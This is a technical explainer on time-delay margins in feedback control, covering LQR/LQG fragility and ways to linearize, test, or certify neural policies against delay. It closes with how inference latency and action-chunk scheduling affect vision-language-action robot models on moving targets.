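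For small angles, an upright pendulum of length $l$ with all its mass at the tip falls at a rate $p = \sqrt{g/l}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At a length of 1 m, $p$ is 3.1 per second and the delay limit is 0.64 seconds. At 25 cm, the limit is half that, which is one reason a broom is easier to balance on a fingertip than a pencil.

Real controllers can fail at much shorter delays. The University of Waterloo's *Inverted Pendulum with Delayed Feedback* shows an experiment in which a moving base balanced a pendulum under different feedback delays. The pendulum stayed upright for delays below about 62 ms. By the formula above, $2/p$ would be that short only for a pendulum about 1 cm long, so the control law rather than the pendulum probably set the limit.

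Other plants have different limits. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, restate the bound for growing oscillations. If a plant's errors grow as $e^{pt}$ while oscillating at frequency $\omega$, write $r = \sqrt{p^2+\omega^2}$ and let $\theta$ be the angle whose tangent is $\omega/p$. The delay margin is then at most

$$\frac{1}{r}\bigl(\pi\sin\theta + 2\max\{\cos\theta,\ \theta\sin\theta\}\bigr).$$

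If the plant does not oscillate, $\theta$ is zero and the bound is again $2/p$. If it oscillates at a constant amplitude, $\theta$ is 90° and the bound is $2\pi/\omega$, one full period.

If a plant first moves in the wrong direction, and this response corresponds to a rate $z$ larger than $p$, the limit drops to $2/p - 2/z$. The closer $z$ is to $p$, the less delay any LTI controller can tolerate.

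A plant that is stable by itself has no such limit, because a controller that does nothing tolerates any delay. The robot hand has no limit either, because a small enough $k$ makes $\pi/2k$ as long as desired. For unstable plants, Middleton and Miller note that linear controllers whose rule changes periodically over time can reach any delay margin. For LTI controllers, Ringh and colleagues describe the exact maximum as unsolved in general. A neural policy is not linear, so its margin has to be measured or approximated.

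### Optimal but fragile

Before engineers trained neural policies to maximize reward, they already had a way to calculate an optimal controller for linear plants. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) minimizes the total of a penalty on squared errors and a penalty on squared control effort. For the runaway plant, with a weight of $q$ on the error and 1 on the effort, the best gain is

$$k = a + \sqrt{a^2+q}.$$

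Since $q$ cannot be negative, $k$ is at least $2a$. Halving the gain therefore leaves it at or above $a$, the point at which control is lost. The ratio $a/k$ is also at most one half, so the phase margin $\arccos(a/k)$ is at least 60°.

With any LQR that measures the plant's full state, the loop stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, and its phase margin is at least 60°. Flight control still uses this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) applies it to a controller that suppresses a rolling oscillation in aircraft.

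But the guaranteed phase margin does not guarantee a minimum delay margin. In the table, $k = 4$ is the optimal gain when the error weight $q$ is zero, and $k = 20$ is optimal when $q = 320$. The second controller exceeds the guaranteed phase margin by 24° but becomes unstable at a delay of 74 ms. As $q$ increases further, the optimal controller's delay margin approaches zero.

Even the guarantee for gain and phase requires perfect measurements of the full state, which a robot rarely has. Controllers usually rely instead on an estimator, a program that reconstructs the state from noisy and incomplete measurements. The *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller combines the optimal regulator with the optimal estimator and is optimal under noise of a known strength. In 1978, John Doyle showed by example that it has no guaranteed gain or phase margins.

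His plant has two state variables, both unstable, and the controller receives a noisy measurement of only one. Two weights shape the design: $q$ for the penalty on errors and $\sigma$ for the strength of random disturbances. The loop becomes unstable if its gain rises by more than a fraction

$$\frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})}.$$

This is 5.6% with both weights at 1 and 1% with both at 60, and larger weights can make it as small as desired. Each controller is optimal for its weights.

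The delay margin also shrinks, but by less. With both weights at 1, an LQR that measures both variables has a phase margin of 62° and a delay margin of 271 ms. Adding the estimator cuts the phase margin to 9°, but it also lowers the crossover frequency to less than a third of its previous value, so the delay margin only halves, to 132 ms.

An estimator does not always reduce the stability margins. In the wing-rock controller, adding a disturbance estimator leaves the margins at the control inputs unchanged. Doyle's result means that engineers have to check the margins of each design, because optimality does not guarantee them. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, draw the same lesson for learned controllers and treat robustness as a separate goal alongside performance. Like the LQG controller, policies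 that work from camera images have to infer the state from incomplete measurements.

### The delay in holding an action

The calculations so far assume a controller that updates its output continuously, but a policy updates its action once per control step and holds it until the next. Between updates, the age of the held action grows from zero to one control period. Its average age is half a period, so holding the action acts roughly like an extra delay of that length.

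In a worked example from MIT, a loop with a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second and a control period of 25 ms loses about 7.2° of phase to a delay of half a period. If computing the action takes another full period, the total delay is one and a half periods, according to MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control*.

The delay from holding each action until the next control step can decide whether a loop is stable. The runaway plant with $k = 20$ has a delay margin of 74 ms. At 20 Hz, holding uses about 25 ms and leaves 49 ms for everything else (an exact calculation gives 47 ms). If the policy takes a full 50 ms step to compute, the loop is unstable before an experimenter adds any delay. At 50 Hz, holding uses only 10 ms. With a latency of 40 ms, like that of the assembly arm, the loop would become unstable at an added delay of about 24 ms.

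The half-period rule fails when the control period is long compared with the timescale of the plant's own motion. Ghimire and colleagues tested their oscillator with different holding periods. With a period of 0.2 seconds, the oscillation died out at nearly the same rate as with a constant delay of 0.1 seconds, as the rule predicts. With a period of 1 second, the loop was stable, although the constant delay of 0.5 seconds that the rule gives would make it unstable. Lecture notes from MIT (2010) recommend a sampling frequency about 15 times the highest frequency that the loop has to follow. If the crossover frequency approximates that highest frequency, the loop with $k = 20$ would need to sample at almost 50 Hz.

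## Measuring the delay margin of a neural policy

The formulas for the delay margin require a gain, such as the $k$ of the robot hand, but a neural network has no single gain. It may respond strongly to a small error and only slightly more strongly to a large one. Researchers therefore replace the network with its slope at one state, add delay in experiments until the loop fails, or restrict the network so that they can prove a margin.

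### Replacing the network with its slope

Near an equilibrium, a smooth network's output changes almost in proportion to small deviations in the state, so the network acts like a set of fixed gains. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations of an optimal state-feedback*, used this approximation to calculate delay margins for a simulated drone. The drone moves in a vertical plane, and its state consists of two position coordinates, two velocities and a tilt angle. The network sets the thrust and the rate of tilting. It learned to imitate 200,000 optimal flights to a hover, which a much slower method had computed in advance.

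The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the state in which the drone hovers under the network's control. It lies slightly off the target, so Izzo and colleagues shift the coordinates to put it at zero.
2. Differentiate the drone's equations of motion. This gives a matrix $A_s$, which describes how the drone moves after a small disturbance if the commands do not change.
3. Differentiate the network with the same software that computes slopes during training. Combined with the effect of each command on the drone, this gives a second matrix, $A_N$, for the network's corrections.
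4. Delay only the corrections:

$$x'(t) = A_s\,x(t) + A_N\,x(t-T).$$

5. Look for motions that grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$. They exist for every $\lambda$ that solves

$$\det\left(A_s + A_N e^{-\lambda T} - \lambda I\right) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Increase $T$ from zero until the real part of some $\lambda$ reaches zero. At this critical delay, a disturbance no longer dies out.

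With a single state variable, $A_s = a$ and $A_N = -k$, and setting $\lambda = i\omega$ gives the delay margin found earlier for the runaway plant. With five variables, a computer has to find the roots. The equation has infinitely many roots, so the solver needs a good initial guess. Izzo and colleagues get this guess from a *Padé approximation*, which replaces $e^{-\lambda T}$ with a ratio of two polynomials, and then solve the exact equation.

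The approximation alone can be badly wrong. *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis* (Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues, 2009) compares the simplest version of the approximation with the exact answer for a plant with $a = -1$ and $k = 2$. The approximation gives a delay margin of 2 seconds, but the true value is 1.21 seconds. Wafi (2026) also warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* that a stability test on the approximation applies only to the approximate model.

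Izzo and colleagues trained 27 networks with one to nine hidden layers. All of them hover stably without delay, but their critical delays differ widely:

| Hidden layers | Imitation error with 100 units per layer (× 1,000) | Critical delay, 50 units | 100 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3 | 137 ms | 140 ms | 134 ms |
| 2 | 8.4 | 34 ms | 29 ms | 26 ms |
| 3 | 7.2 | 23 ms | 22 ms | 24 ms |
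| 4 | 6.1 | 26 ms | 32 ms | 50 ms |
| 5 | 6.1 | 37 ms | 37 ms | 60 ms |
| 6 | 6.4 | 39 ms | 91 ms | 43 ms |
| 7 | 5.9 | 56 ms | 71 ms | 50 ms |
| 8 | 6.0 | 69 ms | 59 ms | 42 ms |
| 9 | 6.0 | 91 ms | 47 ms | 24 ms |

The networks with one hidden layer imitate the optimal flights worst and tolerate the most delay, possibly because the optimal command jumps at the target, where the drone switches to hovering. A network that fits this jump more closely needs steeper slopes, which means a higher gain. Izzo and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it would not account for the differences among the deeper networks. Those with nine layers imitate about equally well, yet their critical delays range from 24 to 91 ms. Each value comes from one trained network and could also change with random differences between training runs.

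With 100 units per layer and no delay, the slowest disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in 1.97 seconds for the policy with one hidden layer and 2.09 seconds for the policy with two. Their critical delays are 140 ms and 29 ms, a difference that tests without delay would not have revealed.

### A margin that holds only near hover

The slopes at hover describe only small disturbances around hover. Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019) applied the same method in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations of Optimality Principles* to a network trained to fly to a target almost as fast as possible, and calculated a margin of 63.8 ms. They then simulated a complete flight with delays of 0, 18 and 36 ms. The flight became less stable as the delay grew, until the drone could neither follow the optimal path nor hover at the end.

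This happened at little more than half the calculated margin, but it does not contradict the calculation. At 36 ms, the drone should stay in a hover if it gets close enough to one, and the simulated drone apparently never got that close. Li and colleagues note that the margin mostly concerns hovering.

A limit on the strength of the correction can have this effect even in a very simple loop. For example, a policy might control the runaway plant with $a = 2$ by pushing back with $10\tanh x$. For small errors, the push is nearly $10x$, so the delay margin at zero is 140 ms. The push levels off at 10 for large errors, and the plant's growth, $2x$, exceeds it once $x$ passes 5.

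Without delay, the policy recovers from a start at $x = 4.5$. With delay, the error grows unopposed until the first push arrives. After 53 ms it reaches 5, and no later push is strong enough to bring it back. From this start, the loop therefore fails at a delay of 53 ms, well under half the delay margin.

Izzo and colleagues also developed a way to study stability away from hover by calculating how a slight change in the starting state changes the whole flight. They applied it only to flights without delay.

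### Injecting delay and searching for the limit

An experiment with added delay needs neither the network's slopes nor a model of the robot, and it can start from any state. Turchetta and colleagues estimate the delay margin this way for a *Furuta pendulum*, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm from side to side to balance an upright pendulum hinged to its end.

Their procedure is a binary search:

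1. List the delays to consider, from shortest to longest.
2. Apply the middle one and start the pendulum near its upright position.
3. Run the controller for five seconds. The run counts as stable if, throughout the fifth second, the pendulum stays within 4° of upright and the arm within 8° of its target.
4. Repeat until there are five runs. The delay passes if all five are stable.
5. After a pass, discard all shorter delays. After a failure, discard all longer ones. Continue with the middle of those that remain.

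Suppose the list runs from 10 to 150 ms in steps of 10, and the loop is the runaway plant with $k = 20$, which has a delay margin of 74 ms. The search tests 80 ms, which fails, and then 40, 60 and 70 ms, which pass. These four tests show that the margin is between 70 and 80 ms, whereas testing the whole list would take fifteen.

Turchetta and colleagues used this search to train controllers for robustness. Each controller outputs a weighted sum of two angles and two angular velocities, with four learned weights. This is far simpler than a neural network, but the search treats the controller as a black box, so it would work the same way with a network.

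They chose the four numbers using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one. In one version, they maximized only the reward. In another, they sought both a high reward and a large delay margin. In a third, they replaced the delay margin with the lower gain margin, which measures how much weaker the motor commands can become before the pendulum becomes unstable.

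Five controllers per version were trained in simulation, and each was run five times on a real pendulum. A run failed if the pendulum tilted more than 20°.

| Training objective | Failures, standard pendulum | Average time to failure | Failures with 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 0.92 s | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 4.61 s | 84% |
| Reward and gain margin | 0% | no failures | 0% |

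Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin worked better because its estimates are less noisy. The hardware tests varied noise and mass but added no delay, so they show how well the controllers transferred to a real machine but don't measure how much delay the controllers tolerated there.

### When the search gives a wrong answer

A five-second run can miss an instability that develops slowly. In the loop with $k = 20$, a delay of 75 ms exceeds the delay margin by about 1 ms, and the swings double only about every five seconds. A swing of 1° would grow to about 2° by the end of the run and stay within a 4° limit. At 80 ms, the same swing would grow about fortyfold and exceed the limit, so a short run overestimates this loop's margin by only about 2 ms.

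Turchetta and colleagues argue that slow divergence is rare in practice. Even so, they ran longer simulations of the most promising controllers, and some that had looked stable proved unstable.

Slow divergence may be a greater risk for policies with memory. *React to Surprises* (2025) reports that policies built on LSTMs, networks that carry information from one step to the next, became unstable when they ran longer than their training episodes, even without added delay. A delay test on such a policy should therefore run longer than the training episodes and include a comparison run of the same length with no added delay.

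Binary search also assumes that if a loop is unstable at one delay, it is unstable at every longer delay. The oscillator that Ghimire and colleagues studied violates this assumption because it loses stability at about 0.14 seconds but is stable again at 1 second. A search between 0 and 2 seconds would start at 1 second, record a pass and skip all shorter delays. It would report a margin of at least 1 second, about seven times the true value.

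Testing delays in increasing order and stopping at the first failure avoids this error if the steps are small enough not to skip the unstable range, but it takes more runs. The linearized calculation also avoids the error if it follows the roots from zero delay upward, because it then finds the first crossing.

### Bounds from flight control

Engineers injected delay into adaptive flight controllers before they injected it into neural policies. An adaptive controller changes its gains during flight when the aircraft responds differently from a reference model. Because the gains depend on the aircraft's motion, the loop is nonlinear and has no phase margin in the usual sense.

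Nguyen and colleagues say the most direct way to find the delay margin of such a controller is to simulate it with a delay added to its commands, and adjust the delay until the loop is on the verge of instability. In one of their examples, simulation put the margin at about 0.41 seconds, while a linear approximation at the start of the run gave 0.59 seconds. But they do not consider simulation sufficient for accepting a controller in safety-critical aircraft, because it shows only that the tested flights were stable. Another starting state might still lead to a crash.

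In *Time Delay Margin Analysis for an Adaptive Controller*, Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas computed upper and lower bounds on the delay margin, using a model of the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA flew in the 1960s. They required a margin of 140 ms, equivalent to a phase margin of 45° at 5.6 radians per second. With adaptation switched off, the loop is linear and its exact margin is about 151 ms.

The upper bound came from simulating flights from many random starting states and increasing the delay until one diverged. A single divergent flight shows that the loop can fail at that delay. The bound fell as the adaptation rate rose, and it was below 140 ms at all but very low rates. The controller therefore missed the requirement at any rate high enough for adaptation to be useful.

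For the lower bound, they looked for a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that never increases as the aircraft moves. If one exists for all delays up to some value, the aircraft returns to steady flight from every starting state in a region around it. A computer searched for this function among polynomials that are sums of squares, since these cannot be negative.

At low adaptation rates, where the true margin is close to 151 ms, this search proved a margin of 94 ms with simple polynomials and 110 ms with more complex ones. The calculation with simple polynomials took about 15 minutes on a laptop, while the one with more complex polynomials took about three hours on a faster computer for each delay tested.

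Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that the loop is unstable, so the lower bound can be far below the true delay margin. But a successful proof covers every delay up to the bound, so it rules out any unstable range of shorter delays that a binary search could miss.

The method needs polynomial equations, and Dorobantu and colleagues put its practical limit at roughly 8 to 10 state variables. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) extends this kind of proof to neural networks, but for loops without delay.

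In *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019) applied the injection test to a conventional autopilot whose gains were set by a network they had trained. They inserted a delay before the actuator, increased it until the loop became unstable, and read the frequency $f$ at which it oscillated. They took the phase shift that the delay $T$ causes at this frequency, $360fT$ degrees, as the phase margin. It exceeded 45° at the three altitudes they report.

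In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) compare four learning algorithms with a classical controller. Their criteria include delay margin, gain margin, tracking accuracy and control effort. They argue that a controller that tracks perfectly but lacks robustness has little practical value.

### Proving a margin during training

The methods described so far assess a finished controller. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) describes how to train a network so that every accepted version has a proven *disk margin*.

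The disk margin addresses a weakness of the gain and phase margins, which each allow only one change at a time. A loop may tolerate a large change in gain or a large extra lag, yet fail when small amounts of both occur together. To cover such combinations, imagine multiplying the controller's output by a complex number. Its size changes the gain, and its angle shifts the phase. In the symmetric version of the disk margin, the loop must remain stable for every number

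$$\frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2} \qquad\text{with}\qquad |\delta| < \alpha.$$

These numbers fill a disk in the complex plane. For $\alpha = 0.353$, the disk includes gains between 0.70 and 1.43, phase shifts of up to 20° in either direction, and combinations of smaller gain and phase changes. Junnarkar and colleagues also let $\delta$ be an unknown system, possibly nonlinear and time-varying, that amplifies signals by less than $\alpha$.

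The proof separates the network into a linear part and its *activation functions*, the simple curves that make a network nonlinear. For two common choices, tanh and ReLU, the output always lies between zero and the input, so each activation function behaves like a gain between 0 and 1. The proof requires a Lyapunov function that works for all such gains and for every permitted $\delta$. These gains describe many networks besides the real one, so the proof can fail even when the real loop is stable.

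Each reinforcement learning step in training changes the network's weights to increase the reward. The program then checks whether it can prove the disk margin for the new weights. If it cannot, it replaces them with nearby weights for which the proof succeeds, which is called *projection*.

The proof depends on a plant model that is linear and time-invariant, apart from nonlinear effects that can be bounded. The network also has no bias terms, so it does not shift the equilibrium.

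Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that carries a flexible rod. They trained the policy on the flexible model but proved the margin for a simpler model with a rigid rod. The proof extends to the flexible rod only if bending has no more effect than the disk allows. The simulation also capped the force at 20 newtons, a limit the rigid model does not include.

The guarantee reduced performance. Networks without a guarantee earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, the certified network earned about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for motors whose real dynamics include small lags that the model omits. To keep the required margin, the designer has to penalize control effort more heavily, which makes the controller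 less aggressive.

A neural policy's disk margin does not translate directly into milliseconds of delay, because the policy has no fixed crossover frequency. In a linear loop with a single crossover, the allowable delay is the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency, so a margin of 20° at 10 radians per second allows 35 ms. A proof of a 20° disk margin for a neural policy does not cover even a very short pure delay, because any delay shifts sufficiently fast oscillations by more than 20°. A network with a certified disk margin therefore still needs a delay test or a proof that includes the delay.

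### Proofs that include the delay

Wafi gives such a proof for policies whose output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the state. If the plant has one variable and settles by itself at a rate of 1 per second, the loop is stable under any constant delay as long as $L$ is below 1. This is essentially the limit on $k$ in Frazzoli's example, which has the same plant and a linear controller.

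Wafi's condition requires the plant to be stable without control, so it can never hold for an unstable plant such as an upright pendulum. It is also a check on a finished policy, because ordinary training does not enforce it.

*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) proves stability under every constant delay for another special class of systems, in which state variables that start at or above zero never become negative. This is true of chemical concentrations but not of a robot's tilt. The guarantee also applies only to a region around the resting state.

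Proven margins can be close to the true ones. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) analyzes filters that override a controller's command when it would lead out of a safe region. In an example with two state variables, the proven limit on the gain was 6.154 and the exact limit was 6.155. Before the controller was redesigned, the loop was much less robust while the filter was intervening than while it was inactive, so a delay test that never triggers the filter would miss this weakness.

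Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, train the network first and accept it only if it then passes independent stability checks. Alves Neto finds that most reinforcement learning methods designed for delayed systems perform better in experiments but offer no formal guarantee of stability, and lists proofs for variable and random delays among the open problems. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications*, address the related case of a network that updates its commands at irregular intervals.

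## Old observations and pauses in robots that plan several actions at once

The delay margins calculated so far assume a policy that chooses one action per control step. Most VLA models are too slow for that. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a VLA model with three billion parameters. On a fast graphics card, π0 takes 46 ms to process its inputs before it begins to generate actions, while the robot's controller needs a new action every 20 ms.

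Such models therefore predict an *action chunk*, a sequence of $K$ future actions, in a single run. The robot usually carries out only $H$ of these actions before a new chunk takes over, and $H$ is called the *execution horizon*. With a longer horizon, each run of the model covers more actions, but the robot acts for longer on a single image.

Too long a horizon can lower the success rate even if nothing in the scene moves by itself. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, varied $H$ for SmolVLA, a small VLA model that predicts 50 actions at a time, on simulated tasks with stationary objects. The robot succeeded in 98% of 50 attempts with $H = 16$ but only 38% with $H = 50$, presumably because its own small errors went uncorrected until the next image. The success rate was also lower with $H = 1$, at 82%. Black and colleagues explain that frequent changes of chunk make jerky motion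 more likely, because successive chunks may follow different strategies.

### Three ways to schedule inference

What latency does to such a robot depends on what the robot does while the policy computes. Wen and colleagues compare three schedules in *VLALagBench*, with a latency of $L$ control steps:

- Under synchronous execution, the robot takes an image, holds still for $L$ steps until the chunk arrives, and carries out its first $H$ actions. Then it stops again.
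- Under lazy asynchronous execution, the next inference starts when $L$ actions of the current chunk remain, so the robot never stops. The first $L$ actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives. The robot skips them and carries out the following $H$.
- Under continuous asynchronous execution, a new inference starts as soon as the last one ends. The robot switches to every new chunk on arrival, skips its first $L$ actions and carries out the next $L$, so that $H = L$.

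The timeline below shows all three for a latency of 100 ms at 20 Hz ($L = 2$), with $H = 5$ for the first two. Each letter stands for an image and the chunk computed from it. B3 is the action that chunk B plans for the third step after image B, and the number in parentheses is the age of the image in steps.

| Step | Synchronous | Lazy asynchronous | Continuous asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | image B, wait | image B, A5 (5) | image B, A2 (2) |
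| 1 | wait | A6 (6) | A3 (3) |
| 2 | B0 (2) | B2 (2) | image C, B2 (2) |
| 3 | B1 (3) | B3 (3) | B3 (3) |
| 4 | B2 (4) | B4 (4) | image D, C2 (2) |
| 5 | B3 (5) | image C, B5 (5) | C3 (3) |
| 6 | B4 (6) | B6 (6) | image E, D2 (2) |
| 7 | image C, wait | C2 (2) | D3 (3) |
| 8 | wait | C3 (3) | image F, E2 (2) |

Skipping the outdated actions matters because the robot has already made those movements. *Same Path, Less Time* tested a fast-moving variant of asynchronous execution on stationary objects and reported that success fell from 93.5% to 71.0% when the robot started each chunk at its first action instead of skipping ahead.

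The average age of the image behind the current action is the *observation staleness*, $\bar s$. In the first two schedules, the ages run from 2 to 6 steps, with an average of 4. In the third they alternate between 2 and 3. In general,

$$\bar s_{\text{sync}} = \bar s_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{H-1}{2} + L, \qquad \bar s_{\text{cont}} = \frac{3L-1}{2}.$$

With $H = 5$ and no latency, synchronous execution has a staleness of 2 steps, or 100 ms at 20 Hz, so a policy that works in chunks can act on old observations even with zero added delay. Continuous execution with a latency of one step has a staleness of 1 step, so it uses fresher images than synchronous execution without latency. This advantage shrinks as latency grows, and at $L = 5$ the lazy and continuous schedules are identical.

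Acting on fresher images takes more computing time because the policy has to run more often. In the timeline, it runs once every seven steps under the synchronous schedule, every five under the lazy one and every two under the continuous one.

Synchronous and lazy execution act on equally old observations, but only synchronous execution pauses. Running both at the same latency therefore lets an experimenter separate the harm done by pauses from the harm done by old observations.

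### Which tasks suffer

*VLALagBench* builds on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks in which objects normally stand still. Wen and colleagues made the target move in four of these tasks. The robot has to drop a package of cream cheese into a moving basket (release), place a bowl on a moving plate (set-down), pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet (grasping), or pull open the drawer of a moving cabinet.

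The target follows a closed loop at a constant speed between 0.001 m/s (almost still) and 0.2 m/s. Three public VLA models control the arm: π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2. They run at 20 Hz with $H = 5$ in the synchronous and lazy schedules, and latency ranges from 0 to 250 ms in steps of 50 ms. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts. An attempt ends after 600 actions, and waiting does not count towards this limit.

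When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a latency of 100 ms cut π0.5's success rate under synchronous execution from 71.5% to 40.5% in the set-down task (57% retention), but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in the grasping task (86% retention). Each rate comes from 200 attempts, so neither drop is likely to be due to chance. When the target was almost still, even 200 ms of latency changed success by only a few percentage points in any task.

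Part of the difference comes from the precision each task requires. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's center, while the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide. A target moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm in an extra 200 ms of delay, which is two thirds of the plate's tolerance but only about a sixth of the basket's width.

Pauses also make it harder for the robot to keep up with a moving target. The models learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and π0.5 moves the hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target is. In the release task, pauses of 200 ms lowered its average approach speed by 34%, so the arm fell behind the basket. Pauses also kept the gripper from following the moving drawer.

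Most of the added failures occur when the robot tries to grasp the moving bowl. Averaged over all speeds, 200 ms of synchronous latency reduced the share of successful grasps from 85% to 73%. Once the robot held the bowl, its success rate for placing it on the stationary plate fell only from 94% to 91%.

### What asynchronous execution recovers

In the release and drawer tasks, both asynchronous schedules restored π0.5's success to nearly its level without latency, at both 50 ms and 200 ms of latency. Lazy execution leaves staleness unchanged, so pauses must have caused most of the drop in success in these tasks.

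In the set-down task, fresher images helped more. At 0.125 m/s, continuous execution with 50 ms of latency succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 51.5% for synchronous execution without latency. The robot with latency did better because its schedule was also different. With 200 ms of latency, neither asynchronous schedule consistently restored success in the set-down or grasping task.

Asynchronous execution can also reduce success. In the release task with an almost motionless basket, it lowered π0.5's success from 93.0% to 76.0% at 250 ms, while synchronous execution still reached 91.0%. Target motion cannot explain this loss. At that latency, the asynchronous schedules use the second half of each ten-action chunk and the synchronous one uses the first, so the loss may occur because later actions are less accurate. Synchronous execution also sometimes did better with the fastest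 targets. In the set-down task at 0.2 m/s and 250 ms, it succeeded in 19.0% of attempts, compared with 7.0% for lazy and 6.5% for continuous execution.

In two other benchmarks, the better schedule also depended on conditions. At a target speed of 0.06 m/s in *Same Path, Less Time*, π0.5 succeeded in 48.3% of 120 attempts when it kept moving and 40.0% when it stopped to compute. In ReflexBench, Chen and colleagues let the simulated world keep moving during inference in six tasks, such as catching a ball or inserting a peg into a rotating socket. They varied SmolVLA's inference frequency on two of these tasks, picking a cube from a conveyor belt and intercepting a rolling ball. Asynchronous execution was worse than synchronous at low frequencies and better at high ones.

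ReflexBench gives less support to the idea that speed alone solves such tasks. Chen and colleagues improved a VLA model in stages and measured its success on the conveyor-belt task. Training it to predict features of future images raised success from 36.8% to 62.8% with almost no change in latency. Later, cutting inference time from 125 to 65 ms raised success from 71.7% to 73.8%, a gain smaller than the 4.1-point standard deviation between runs.

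### Differences between models

The three models in *VLALagBench* respond to latency differently. In the release task at 0.1 m/s and 200 ms, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57.0% to 92.0% for MolmoAct2. For GR00T N1.7, success rose only from 30.0% to 32.0%.

GR00T can do poorly even without latency. All three models succeed in about 97% of attempts when objects start where the original LIBERO tasks put them. When Wen and colleagues moved the starting point to other places along the target's path, GR00T's success without latency fell to 56.0% in the set-down task, even though the plate was almost still. MolmoAct2 reached 74.0% and π0.5 93.5%. GR00T's retention would therefore compare one poor result with another.

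Without latency, MolmoAct2's success in the set-down task rose from 74.0% to 100% when the plate's speed increased from 0.001 to 0.025 m/s. The model tended to leave the bowl on the plate's rim and stop, and the faster plate dragged the bowl the rest of the way on.

Wen and colleagues checked their findings in a second simulator with a policy that had learned from moving objects. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) had trained this policy on 200,000 simulated demonstrations for *DynamicVLA*. Under synchronous execution, a latency of 240 ms lowered the target speed at which the policy succeeded in half its attempts from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for release and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for grasping. The latency did not reduce its success with almost motionless targets.

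The remedies transferred less consistently. At 240 ms, lazy execution kept grasping success within 7.5 percentage points of its level without latency at every speed, but improved release only slightly. With an almost motionless box at 120 ms, success was 73.0% under continuous execution and 99.5% under lazy execution, mostly because the robot dropped the can too early under continuous execution, a timing error that more frequent inference did not correct.

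Wen and colleagues ran MolmoAct2 on a real arm at 30 Hz with latencies of 267 to 467 ms. All attempts succeeded when the target was stationary. When a motor pulled the target along a straight 30 cm path at 0.02 m/s, raising latency from 267 to 467 ms reduced successful grasps of a small bag from three in five attempts to none, and successful drops of the bag into a small bowl from five in five to three in five.

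With the bowl moving at 0.05 m/s and a latency of 267 ms, the robot succeeded in two of five attempts under synchronous execution, four of five under lazy execution and all five under continuous execution. This order matches the simulations, but with only five attempts each, a gap as large as the one between synchronous and continuous execution would occur by chance about one time in six even if the two were equally good.

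### Latency as a faster target

If latency makes a moving target harder to reach, its effect may resemble that of a faster target. Wen and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let $S_0(v)$ be the success rate at target speed $v$ under synchronous execution without latency. For any other combination of schedule and latency, they estimate the success rate $S(v)$ as

$$S(v) \approx S_0(\lambda v), \qquad \lambda = 1 + a\left(\frac{\bar s}{\bar s_0} - 1\right) + b\,\frac{w}{H}.$$

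Here $\bar s$ is the staleness under the new conditions, $\bar s_0$ is the staleness without latency, and $w$ is the number of steps the robot waits per chunk. The coefficient $a$ measures sensitivity to old observations, and $b$ measures sensitivity to pauses. Both are fitted separately for each policy and task, using measured success rates.

For π0.5 in the set-down task, $a = 0.33$ and $b = 0.32$. With $H = 5$ and a synchronous latency of 100 ms, staleness rises from 2 to 4 steps and the robot waits 2 steps for every 5 actions, so

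$$\lambda = 1 + 0.33\left(\frac{4}{2} - 1\right) + 0.32\cdot\frac{2}{5} \approx 1.46.$$

A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s would be without latency. Lazy execution removes the last term, which leaves a factor of 1.33. The same calculation for the other tasks shows how much of the harm lazy execution can undo:

| Task (π0.5, 100 ms) | $a$ | $b$ | Factor, synchronous | Factor, lazy |
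|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 0.97 |

Latency affects the set-down and drawer tasks about equally under synchronous execution. Lazy execution removes the whole effect in the drawer task, because only the pauses do harm there, but most of the effect remains in the set-down task.

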